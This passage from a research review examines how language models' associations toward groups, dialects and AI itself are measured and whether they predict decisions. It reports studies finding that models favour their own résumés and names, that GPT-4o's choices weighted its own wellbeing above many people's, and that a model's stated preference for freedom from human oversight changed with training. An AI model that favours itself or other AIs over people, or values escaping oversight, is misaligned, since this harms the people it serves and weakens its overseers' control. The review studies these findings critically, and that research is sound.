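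The valence results were similar under two ways of normalising the activation, but the emotions associated with Democrats and Republicans depended on the method. With one method, people associated Republicans with negative emotions and Democrats with joy and trust. With the other, they associated Republicans more strongly than Democrats with all eight emotions, including joy and sadness. The researchers chose the first method because it fitted a theory of emotion better, so these results are weak evidence about party attitudes.

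The study scored groups only on valence. The lexicon it used also contains arousal and dominance scores, so the same networks could score groups on those dimensions without new data.

### Attitudes toward a Dutch youth variety

People also judge groups by how they speak. Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found that models associate African American English with negative traits. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) studies a variety of Dutch that young people in cities use. Straattaal borrows words such as *doekoe* (money) from languages including Sranan, from Suriname.

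Eighty-three Dutch speakers took an Implicit Association Test and completed a questionnaire. In the test, they strongly associated Straattaal words with names typical of people with a migration background. On 100-point sliders, they rated Straattaal 45 points closer to "with migration background" than Standard Dutch, and 44 points more negatively.

Seven models answered the same questionnaire and, instead of the IAT, took a word association test that Bai and colleagues had designed for language models. The prompt gives two names, such as Samira and Laura, and a list of words, and the model assigns each word to one of the names. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall leaning. If a model assigns 80% of the Straattaal words to Samira and 80% of the standard words to Laura, its score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for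 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On the questionnaire, five of the seven models linked Straattaal to a migration background about as strongly as people did, with differences of 34 to 50 points. But when the prompt did not tell the models whether to answer as a Straattaal speaker, they rated Straattaal only about 25 points more negatively than Standard Dutch on average, compared with 44 points for people.

When told to answer as a Straattaal speaker, every model rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch. Models answering as speakers and as non-speakers differed in evaluation by 68 points. Actual speakers and non-speakers differed by only 21, so the role-play exaggerated the groups' disagreement.

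The IAT and the questionnaire correlated at only 0.19 in people, whereas the word association test and the questionnaire correlated at 0.58 in the models. This correlation rose when the prompt named the two varieties and the two groups (the paper gives both 0.67 and 0.73). Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two measures draw on the same associations in a model but on partly separate processes in a person.

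The human and model correlations are hard to compare directly. The human correlation was calculated across individuals, nearly all of whom had the association, and a correlation tends to be low when scores vary little. The model correlation was calculated across seven models under three instructions, and these differed greatly. Qwen3-30B scored low on both measures, and an instruction to answer as a speaker lowered scores on both. Either of these differences could produce a high correlation even if the two measures worked differently within each model.

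### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests whether this changes scores on the word association test. The study used 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning.

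| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores by about 70% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models but had no significant effect on the other two. The Claude result is better evidence of reasoning's effect than the OpenAI result, because it compares one model with reasoning on and off, while the OpenAI result compares two different models. The researchers only told Llama to think step by step, so its result may be weak evidence about models trained to reason.

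The effect also depended on the stereotype. It was largest for the association between race and guilt, and smallest for skin tone, possibly because *dark* and *light* have many meanings unrelated to people.

To see whether reasoning weakens associations in general, Apsel and Jones tested words that seem neutral but usually appear with pleasant or unpleasant ones. For example, people *cause* damage and *restore* peace. Reasoning did not reduce the models' tendency to match such words with pleasant or unpleasant ones. The researchers favour the explanation that reasoning brings in values from the models' training, which cover race and gender but not the word *cause*. The models may also recognise a test of bias and balance their answers, which would lower the scores without removing the associations.

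The 15 stereotypes came from earlier tests in which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. One concerned Islam, and the bias found there seems to conflict with the favourable associations of *muslim* in the network study. The results can both be right because the models and tasks differ, but a reversal in free associations does not show that a negative association has disappeared.

### The dispute over "implicit"

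Researchers commonly call all these associations implicit. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) describe implicit bias as "subtle, unconscious, and automatic". "Unconscious" and "automatic" come from human psychology, and it's not obvious what they mean for a language model.

The best argument for keeping the term comes from a change in how psychologists understand the IAT. They traditionally took it to reveal attitudes that people were unable or unwilling to express. As Apsel and Jones explain, many now think that people form associations by registering which things occur together, regardless of what they believe about those things. On this view, an implicit association is one learned this way, so a person can have one without holding a hidden opinion. Language models also learn from what occurs together, so they can too. WEAT supports this account because it shows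 that ordinary text contains enough information to reproduce many IAT results.

The term also reflects a real gap between direct and indirect measures. Bai and colleagues found that models which give unbiased answers to direct questions still show stereotypes on indirect tasks. Apsel and Jones report a similar gap for words like *cause* and *restore*, which the models rated about equally pleasant when asked directly. But they compared ratings for only four words on each side, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

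One objection to calling a model's bias "implicit" is that a model has no reaction times from which to infer automatic processing, and no private opinion that its public answers might conceal. Training may have changed its answers more than its vectors, but this doesn't make the vectors its sincere view. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) also argues that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias, because people state some prejudices openly in writing and an embedding learns from those statements as well as from subtler patterns.

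Oldenhof and colleagues tested the word association task on 40 people. In 100 of 160 tests, participants assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. They had probably noticed the two categories and deliberately applied a rule. An indirect question can therefore get a deliberate answer even from people, for whom the distinction between automatic and deliberate answers makes sense. The researchers conclude that "indirect" describes the task better than "implicit", but they keep the usual term for consistency with other work.

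Their argument is convincing for the task itself. "Implicit" is harmless as a label for a kind of measurement, but it is misleading if it suggests a true attitude beneath a polite one. The closest equivalent in a model to the human distinction between implicit and explicit attitudes may be the difference between answering immediately and answering after reasoning. By that standard, Apsel and Jones's results support a distinction for the Claude model but not for Gemini, whose scores were nearly the same with and without reasoning.

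## Attitudes toward AI

A language model's "attitude toward AI" could mean what it associates with the word *AI*, its preference for AI products and AI-written text, how it describes itself, or the weight it gives to the interests of AI systems. These often differ. For example, models tend to choose AI-written product descriptions over human-written ones, but they are less likely to choose a text when it is labeled "AI-generated".

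### How people rate AI and robots

Two surveys from affect control research supply human ratings for comparison. *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports ratings of 25 general labels for technology by 59 US adults. *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shank, Hammond and Sajjad, 2025) reports ratings of 69 well-known technologies by 151 US adults, each of whom saw a random selection. Both surveys used scales from −4 to +4, where 1 again means "slightly".

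| Label | Survey | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 0.48 |
| Robot | 2020 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| Bot | 2020 | −0.38 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Computer | 2020 | 2.06 | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Robot | 2025 | 0.69 | 1.91 | 1.32 |
| Humanlike robot | 2025 | −0.18 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Chatbot | 2025 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.74 |
| Virtual assistant | 2025 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.99 |
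| Next word prediction algorithm | 2025 | 1.63 | 1.01 | 0.62 |

People rated artificial intelligence as slightly good and somewhat strong, but less good than an ordinary computer. In the 2020 survey, autonomous or intelligent technologies averaged 0.96 for evaluation, and traditional ones averaged 1.60. The more a technology seemed to act on its own, the less good people thought it was (a correlation of −0.55 across the labels). Familiarity may explain part of this, since people gave higher evaluations to technologies they heard about more often.

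Attitudes toward AI depend heavily on the label used. A language model that answers questions can be called a chatbot or a next word prediction algorithm, but the profiles of those two labels are 1.9 units apart. A chatbot and a humanlike robot have similar evaluations, but the robot seems much stronger. A comparison between people and models therefore has to use the same label for both.

The ratings are also a rough and dated baseline. The evaluation rating for artificial intelligence comes from 59 raters and has a standard error of about 0.2. The later sample was 82% female and averaged 25 years old. Neither survey covers "language model" or ChatGPT, and sentiments toward new technologies may change faster than those toward *mother* or *thunder*.

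### What "AI" connotes in models

No study appears to have measured AI on evaluation, potency and activity across several language models. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) provide the closest evidence on the term itself in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. In the paper's first version, they compared 12 models' activations for the names of 14 academic fields with those for positive phrases such as "The leading academic discipline", negative phrases such as "The most disappointing academic discipline", and neutral phrases. On average, *artificial intelligence* was closer than any other field to the positive phrases, but it was also the closest to the negative and neutral ones.

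This result is weak evidence about evaluation, which depends on the difference between a concept's similarity to the positive end of a scale and its similarity to the negative end. For example, *artificial intelligence* could have a cosine of 0.80 with the positive phrases and 0.79 with the negative ones, while *physics* has cosines of 0.74 and 0.70. *Artificial intelligence* would be closer to both ends, but *physics* would lean further toward the positive one (0.04 against 0.01). Trabelsi and colleagues interpret the finding as evidence that AI is central among academic fields, not that the models represent it as good. The revised paper replaces this test with one on degree programmes.

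In the revised version, the researchers also asked 11 models 100 questions about the best investments, fields of study, industries to work in and startup ideas. AI appeared in about three quarters of the top-five lists, nearly always in first place. These questions have no correct answers, and AI may have been a sensible recommendation. The researchers also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and they cite concurrent work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

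Salary estimates can be checked against real pay, which the researchers took from US employers' reports to the government. They compared AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, industry and area. For example, if an AI job pays \$150,000 and a model estimates \$165,000, the estimate is 10% too high. If a matching job pays \$140,000 and the model estimates \$144,200, that estimate is 3% too high, and the bias toward AI is 7 percentage points. The average bias in the study was 7.5 percentage points, and all 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than salaries for the other jobs.

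In a follow-up, the researchers changed only a job's title. AI titles raised the estimates by 10.2%, although actual pay differed by only about 2.7% between matched jobs. This is good evidence that the title causes the overestimate, but weaker evidence about the word *AI*, because a title such as "machine learning engineer" also implies particular skills.

Models also overestimated the number of graduates from AI degree programmes, by 28% more than for neighbouring computing programmes. This may be partly because new programmes have few graduates at first. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference was 15%.

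It is fair to call advice that steers people toward AI careers "pro-AI bias", but such advice does not show that the models evaluate AI favourably. High pay and rapid growth have more to do with potency and activity than with evaluation. A model could overestimate a drug cartel's profits without associating the cartel with anything good.

Training data portray AI in conflicting ways, so the connotation of *AI* is hard to predict. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic public discussion of AI has led models to associate it with innovation and growth. The training data also include science fiction, where AI is often powerful and dangerous. Both sources would raise potency, but they would push evaluation in opposite directions. An average evaluation near zero could therefore result from strong positive and negative associations that cancel out. Researchers could check for this by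 scoring the same label separately in business news, fiction and technical writing.

### Stated trust and bets on algorithms

A model's stated view of AI can also conflict with its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as piloting a plane or recommending music. On average, every model trusted the human expert more, by 5 to 31 points. The label again affected the ratings, as the models trusted an "algorithm" more than an "LLM agent" but less than an "expert algorithm".

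In a second experiment, each model had to bet on either an expert or an algorithm after seeing ten predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better one would choose the algorithm half the time. For predictions of students' performance, the models chose it 70% of the time. Even for heart disease, where they chose it least often, they bet on the algorithm 53% of the time and the expert 35%, with no clear choice in the rest. Five of the eight models identified the better predictor significantly more often when it was the algorithm, in all six tasks.

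The bets may reflect a general expectation that algorithms predict well. That expectation is often reasonable, but the models relied on it even when the evidence in the prompt contradicted it. Both experiments tested the same models, so differences between models cannot explain the conflict. The main results come from mid-2024, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models.

### Preference for AI-written text

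In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour things that other models describe. They collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. These models then chose between two items, one with a human description and one with a model's. The prompts didn't say who had written either text.

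Models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, whereas people chose it 36%. The figures were 78% and 61% for papers, and 70% and 58% for films. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the difference was smaller for products and papers and disappeared for films. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

The human comparison is meant to rule out the possibility that the AI-written texts were better, but it does so only partly. Thirteen research assistants made all the human choices, with six judging each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this baseline preliminary. Models may also choose texts for qualities that mattered less to these readers, such as a complete list of a product's features. Such a model would choose AI-written text even without associating it with AI.

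The different results for GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's writing support this explanation. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's only 55 to 76%. Both writers are AI models, so a preference for AI authorship alone would not produce this gap.

Żatuchin also tested whether models favour their own writing over that of other models, comparing the five cases in which a model judged its own text with the twenty in which it judged another's. For products, models chose the AI-written version 78.8% of the time when it was their own and 77.5% when it was another model's. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. So these models favoured AI-written text even when another model wrote it, and any extra preference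 for their own was small. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) does find self-preference. Models screening résumés favoured those they wrote themselves, with a bias of 67 to 82%. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who did not. The shared taste that Żatuchin describes could explain why models prefer their own résumés to human-written ones, but not why they also prefer them to résumés written by other models, as Xu and colleagues found.

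Self-preference seems to vary between models and to depend largely on style. Żatuchin cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other. He also cites a study in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten recent models each select 20 story elements from a prewritten list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. But some models made selections that nearly every judge rated highly, and some judges gave high scores to everything. After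 the researchers controlled for both and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

### What labels change

Studies that tell judges who wrote a text, truthfully or not, measure something closer to an attitude. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, with versions written by GPT-4. People and 13 models chose which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

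| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. The effect was similar when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", which makes it less likely that the models chose passages labeled as Queneau's because his own writing would have to match his style.

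In this task, models had almost no preference between the unlabelled texts but strongly preferred texts labelled as human-written. The effect could differ for product descriptions or code, where people may care less about who wrote them. Still, a preference for AI-written text in a blind test does not imply a favourable association with AI authorship.

Chae and colleagues found that labels also affect scores when every author is a model. They gave the judges selections of similar quality and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Compared with the blind ratings, the "own" label tended to raise scores and the "another model" label tended to lower them. The judges therefore favoured work they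 were told was their own, but not AI work in general.

### How models describe themselves

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) studied models' associations with their own names. It used a word association test like the one for Straattaal, but with good and bad words and the names of two AI systems, such as GPT and Gemini. A score of 1 means the model assigns all the good words to its own name and all the bad ones to its rival's, and 0.5 means no preference.

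On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini. Through the API, with no prompt identifying the model, it scored 0.53. Adding a line that identified it as ChatGPT raised the score to 0.94. Identifying it as Gemini lowered the score to 0.002, meaning that GPT-4o gave nearly all the good words to Gemini. Models also favoured "Kingo", a fictional model, when the prompt gave them that name.

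The assigned name also affected ratings of job candidates and software, though only slightly. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 on a seven-point scale to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When the prompt said it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 such tests with two models, the option that matched the assigned name scored significantly higher.

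Lehr and colleagues conclude that models have a basic association between *self* and *good*, which attaches to whatever name a model is given. They argue that role-playing does not explain the effect, because instructions to be neutral barely reduced it. This argument is not decisive, since a model can follow an instruction to play Gemini but fail to follow one to be neutral. The effect could also arise because developers train models to present themselves as helpful and honest assistants, or because people tend to write favourably about themselves in the text models learn from. Repeating the test on models that have not had assistant training would help separate these influences, as would giving a model an unflattering identity, such as a discontinued chatbot with a record of serious errors.

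A study of how a model rates its own name should therefore report any identity the prompt gives the model. Otherwise, the same model could appear to favour itself, its rival or neither. The score is also weak evidence of the connotation of *AI*, because both names in the task belong to AI systems.

### The value of AI interests

A model could associate AI with good things without giving any weight to an AI's welfare, much as people can admire a car without thinking that it has interests. *Utility Engineering* (2025) addresses this question by estimating how a model trades off outcomes for people and AIs. It assigns a utility to $N$ units of an outcome $X$, such as $N$ lives saved in a particular country, using a curve of the form

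$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

An exchange rate, estimated from a model's choices between outcomes, is the number of units of one outcome that have the same utility as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o's choices gave more weight to its own wellbeing than to that of many people, including an average middle-class American, and more weight to the wellbeing of other AI agents than to that of some people.

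Exchange rates can exaggerate small differences. If one AI has a utility of $b_{\text{AI}}$, the equivalent number of people is

$$N=e^{(b_{\text{AI}}-b_{\text{person}})/a_{\text{person}}}.$$

A large exchange rate between AIs and people may reflect the model's low sensitivity to the number of people as much as a high regard for AI. The rate depends on $a_{\text{person}}$, which is low when the model's choices depend little on how many people benefit. Suppose the difference in utility between one AI and one person is 2. One AI is then worth about 7 people if $a_{\text{person}}$ is 1 and about 55 if it is 0.5, although the model's preference between one AI and one person is the same in both cases.

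Even so, these results capture something that associations with a name do not. In Lehr and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accessed through the API had no measurable preference for the name *GPT* until the prompt gave it an identity. In *Utility Engineering*, however, its choices favoured its own wellbeing over many people's. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, so this comparison is uncontrolled and only suggestive.

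Training can also change a model's stated preferences about AI interests without changing its measured associations. This happened with freedom from human oversight in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A design for measuring AI on all three axes

A study of AI's affective profile would need several labels, including *artificial intelligence*, *robot*, *chatbot*, *language model* and the names of real and fictional models. For comparison, it should include similarly new or controversial technologies, such as gene editing, and ordinary ones, such as computers. A new and larger sample of people would rate all of them on the scales Shank and colleagues used.

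The comparison technologies are needed because models may give high scores to technology in general. If $E_m$ is a model's evaluation, $E_h$ is people's and $C$ is the average comparison technology, the difference specific to AI is

$$D=[E_m(\text{AI})-E_m(C)]-[E_h(\text{AI})-E_h(C)].$$

In the 2020 survey, people rated artificial intelligence 1.13 and traditional technologies 1.60 on evaluation. If a model rated them 2.6 and 2.8, its rating of AI would be about 1.5 points higher than people's, but $D$ would be only 0.27 because the model would also rate traditional technologies 1.2 points higher. The same calculation works for potency and activity. Researchers should standardise the ratings before calculating $D$, and check whether any difference in potency remains after controlling for evaluation.

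Each model would answer when told nothing about its identity, when told its real identity and when told a false one. It would give its own rating and the rating it expects from most people, on scales presented in both directions. Where possible, researchers would also test the version of the model from before assistant training and score the labels from the model's activations, using the same neutral sentences for every label. As a further check, a judge would score the attitude that free text expresses toward each target, first with the names visible and then with them hidden.

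The same models should then choose between human-written and AI-written texts, labelled correctly, falsely or not at all, and between outcomes that benefit people or AIs. These choices would test whether models that rate AI as better or stronger also favour its products or interests. To separate authorship from style, the texts should include model-edited human writing and human-edited model writing. The study would need many models, because with only 11, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and models from the same developer are not independent.

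## From association scores to decisions about people

Associations are quicker to measure than decisions because one score can cover a group's name in general, whereas a model may make thousands of different decisions about the group's members. Researchers therefore often treat a biased score as a warning of biased decisions. The warning is useful to the extent that scores placing one group nearer to *bad* or *weak* than another improve predictions of whom the model will hire, convict or help.

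Association scores may correctly predict which group each model will favour but not which models will favour it most. Suppose ten models all associate group A with better things than group B, and all recommend A's members for the better jobs. The model with the widest gap in its associations may still have the narrowest gap in its recommendations, in which case an employer could not use the scores to find the fairest model.

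### Early attempts to predict bias in applications

Computer scientists distinguish intrinsic bias, measured in a model's vectors or word probabilities, from extrinsic or application bias, measured in what a finished system does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether intrinsic bias predicts application bias. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings, some more biased than the original and some less, by resampling the training text or by moving the vectors after training. For each version they computed a WEAT effect size, trained a system on the vectors and compared the system's errors for different groups.

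Some of the systems did coreference resolution, working out whether "she" in a sentence refers to, say, the nurse or the farmer. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores correlated moderately with larger gender gaps in coreference errors. With fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, the correlation was not significant. Other systems detected hate speech, and those in English showed no overall relationship. For the share of hate speech each system caught, the correlation was positive for embeddings whose vectors the researchers had moved and negative for those whose training text they had resampled. In Spanish, gender bias had no positive correlation in any condition.

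Coreference probably did best because its test, like WEAT, depends on whether female words lie near words for careers. Detecting hate speech depends more on insults and threats, which have little to do with a career–family axis. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) supports this explanation. It repeats the comparison with word lists taken from the application tests and reports moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even for coreference, an accuracy gap of about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) remained at a WEAT score of zero, so a zero score did not guarantee a fair system.

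Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, extended the question to 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each measure, they computed how much a model's scores varied between groups, then checked whether models with a large variance on an intrinsic measure also had one on an extrinsic measure. Few correlations were significantly positive, and some for religion were significantly negative.

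However, variance doesn't measure the direction of a bias. If a model's vectors disadvantage women and its generated text disadvantages men by the same amount, the two variances are equal, but anyone who used the vectors to predict which group the text disadvantages would pick the wrong one.

Matching the content of the two measures helped here too. A test of how close groups were to pleasant and unpleasant words correlated at only 0.21 with gender differences in how toxic the models' writing was. When Cao and colleagues replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the correlation rose to 0.91, though most of the other correlations were still not significant. A good–bad score can evidently be a poor guide to an outcome involving a different kind of badness.

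The intrinsic measures are also inconsistent with one another. According to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), their results depend on the sentence templates, the vectors and the formula, and two measures that disagree cannot both be good predictors of the same outcome. Most of the applications in these studies also needed further training on labelled examples, which can introduce its own biases. A current model can go straight from a prompt to a decision, so the early failures may not apply to it.

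### The relative decision test

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that associations can predict decisions. GPT-4 had done well on existing tests of bias. For example, when a text didn't contain the answer to a question about two people, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that such tests were too direct. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2, for 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health.

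Each stereotype had two tests. One was the word association test that researchers later adapted for Straattaal, with scores from −1 to 1. In the other, the relative decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided who should get which of two options. The score was the share of decisions that fit the stereotype, so 0.5 meant no bias. The table shows how some of the tests correspond.

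| Stereotype | Words in the association test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Race and negativity | *joyful*, *painful* | Which child should draw "joyful" and which "painful"? |
| Gender and career | *management*, *wedding* | Which spouse should lead the workshop on management and which the one on weddings? |
| Gender and power | *leader*, *supporter* | Which colleague should be the leader and which the supporter? |
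| African and European names | *wonderful*, *awful* | Who should apply to be an executive and who a secretary? |

Averaged over the models, each test showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though not the same 19. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that average association scores with the basic prompts ranged from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but model size was unrelated to bias in decisions, so the two measures did not consistently rise together across models.

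To see whether the association test predicts decisions, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tests in the same prompt, and analysed 617 results. If $s$ is the association score and $P$ the probability of a decision that fits the stereotype, the fitted equation is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=0.46+0.99\,s.$$

Raising the score by one unit multiplies the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68. The paper describes this as an increase in the "chance", which makes it sound larger than it is. The probability rises from 61% at a score of 0 to 81% at a score of 1. At both scores, the best guess is that GPT-4 will follow the stereotype. That guess changes only below −0.46, where the associations clearly contradict the stereotype. The score is therefore more useful for estimating how often GPT-4 will discriminate over many decisions than for predicting any one of them.

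Vectors predicted the decisions less well than the word association test did. GPT-4's own vectors were not available, so Bai and colleagues computed a version of WEAT from one of OpenAI's separate embedding models. For single prompts, the correlation with decisions was 0.35 for the word association test and 0.19 for the vectors. When they averaged the results for each stereotype, the correlations rose to 0.65 and 0.47. The comparison puts the vectors at a disadvantage, because they came from a different model than the decisions did. But the word association test also predicted decisions better in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where the vectors and decisions came from the same model.

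### Shared wording and forced choices

Much of this correlation could come from the format. In the first three rows of the table, the options in the decision are the words that the model has just sorted, or close synonyms. Assigning a drawing of "painful" to a Black child is hardly different from writing *black* next to *painful*. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic, but they also consider the close match a strength, because mismatched tests may have hidden a real relationship in earlier work. The match does make it easier to detect whether an association carries over into a decision about the same thing, but the results are then weaker evidence that it would carry over into other decisions.

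Earlier research suggests that association scores may not predict a model's decisions about people. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with several measures of application bias when both kinds of measure used the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variance in application bias.

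Putting both tests in one prompt also means that the first answers may influence the decisions. A model that has just written *wedding* next to Julia's name may assign her to the wedding workshop merely to stay consistent. Researchers could check this by filling in the first answers at random and seeing whether the decisions change to match. The model also writes the two profiles itself, so it can include traits that justify the stereotypical choice. In one example in the preprint, GPT-4 recommended Jason as head of a project and Sandra as supporter because of his "confidence and dominance" and her "submissive and obedient qualities", all taken from the profiles it had written.

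The prompts also force a choice without giving any basis for it. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT a version of the gender and career task, and it assigned every family word to Sara and every work word to John. Asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the prompt had not specified any criteria and that its answer had followed traditional stereotypes. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what produced its answer. But the task does lack a right answer, and following the stereotype is one way to make sense of it.

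Forced choices can also magnify a small preference. If a model would rate one candidate 7.1 out of 10 and the other 7.0, it may give the better job to the first every time. To test this, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 judge one person and one option at a time, answering yes or no. Its answers were less biased but not neutral. On a scale where 1 means always saying yes, it averaged 0.97 for giving favourable options to members of marginalised groups and 0.93 for giving them to others. For unfavourable options, the averages were 0.85 and 0.59. The forced choice is realistic in that employers do compare applicants, but unrealistic in that the model knows nothing about the applicants except what it has made up.

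### Decisions based on dialect

A second influential study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), gave models short texts in either African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writer was like, without naming any group. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), covers 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

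They compared the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African American English with those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in studies from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The models' associations were closest to the stereotypes of 1933. On a scale of favourability from −2 to 2, the models' top five adjectives were more negative than those from 1933. GPT-4's top five were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its top five were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*.

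Hofmann and colleagues also found that each of the eight grammatical features and spellings they tested, such as *finna* for the immediate future and *ain't*, triggered the stereotypes by itself, and that texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. They report that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard English could adequately explain the results.

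The models' hypothetical decisions went in the same direction. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, were more likely to convict them of crimes, and more often chose the death penalty for them in murder cases. Larger models were no better. Training on human feedback widened the gap between a model's explicit statements about African Americans and its associations with the dialect.

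The decisions don't reuse the words from the association test, so shared wording can't explain why the two agree. The results show that changing the dialect affects both the traits a model infers and the decisions it makes. They are weaker evidence that the traits cause the decisions, since dialect could influence each separately. Comparing the grammatical features would help test this. If the traits do cause the decisions, and *finna* evokes worse traits than *ain't*, then *finna* should also lead to harsher criminal sentences.

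The prompts for these decisions also contained little relevant information. A defendant's way of speaking is not evidence of guilt, but if a prompt contains almost nothing else, it is the only thing that can change the answer.

Researchers from both groups later worked together on *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). They found that models trained to avoid bias often fail to represent race internally, and argue that this increases implicit bias, much as people who claim not to notice race can still discriminate. If so, a weak racial association in a model's vectors might be a sign of greater implicit bias.

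### Chilean surnames and qualified candidates

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) gave models the facts that the earlier tests had left out. It compared 10 surnames typical of Chile's elite with 10 common Chilean surnames and 10 rare ones. The rare surnames were included in case models react to unusual names of any kind.

X measured associations by giving eight models only a surname and asking them to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. It measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main comparison changed only the name. The table gives the difference between elite and common surnames, in points for the associations and in standard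 deviations for the decisions.

| Model | Association | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.03 |

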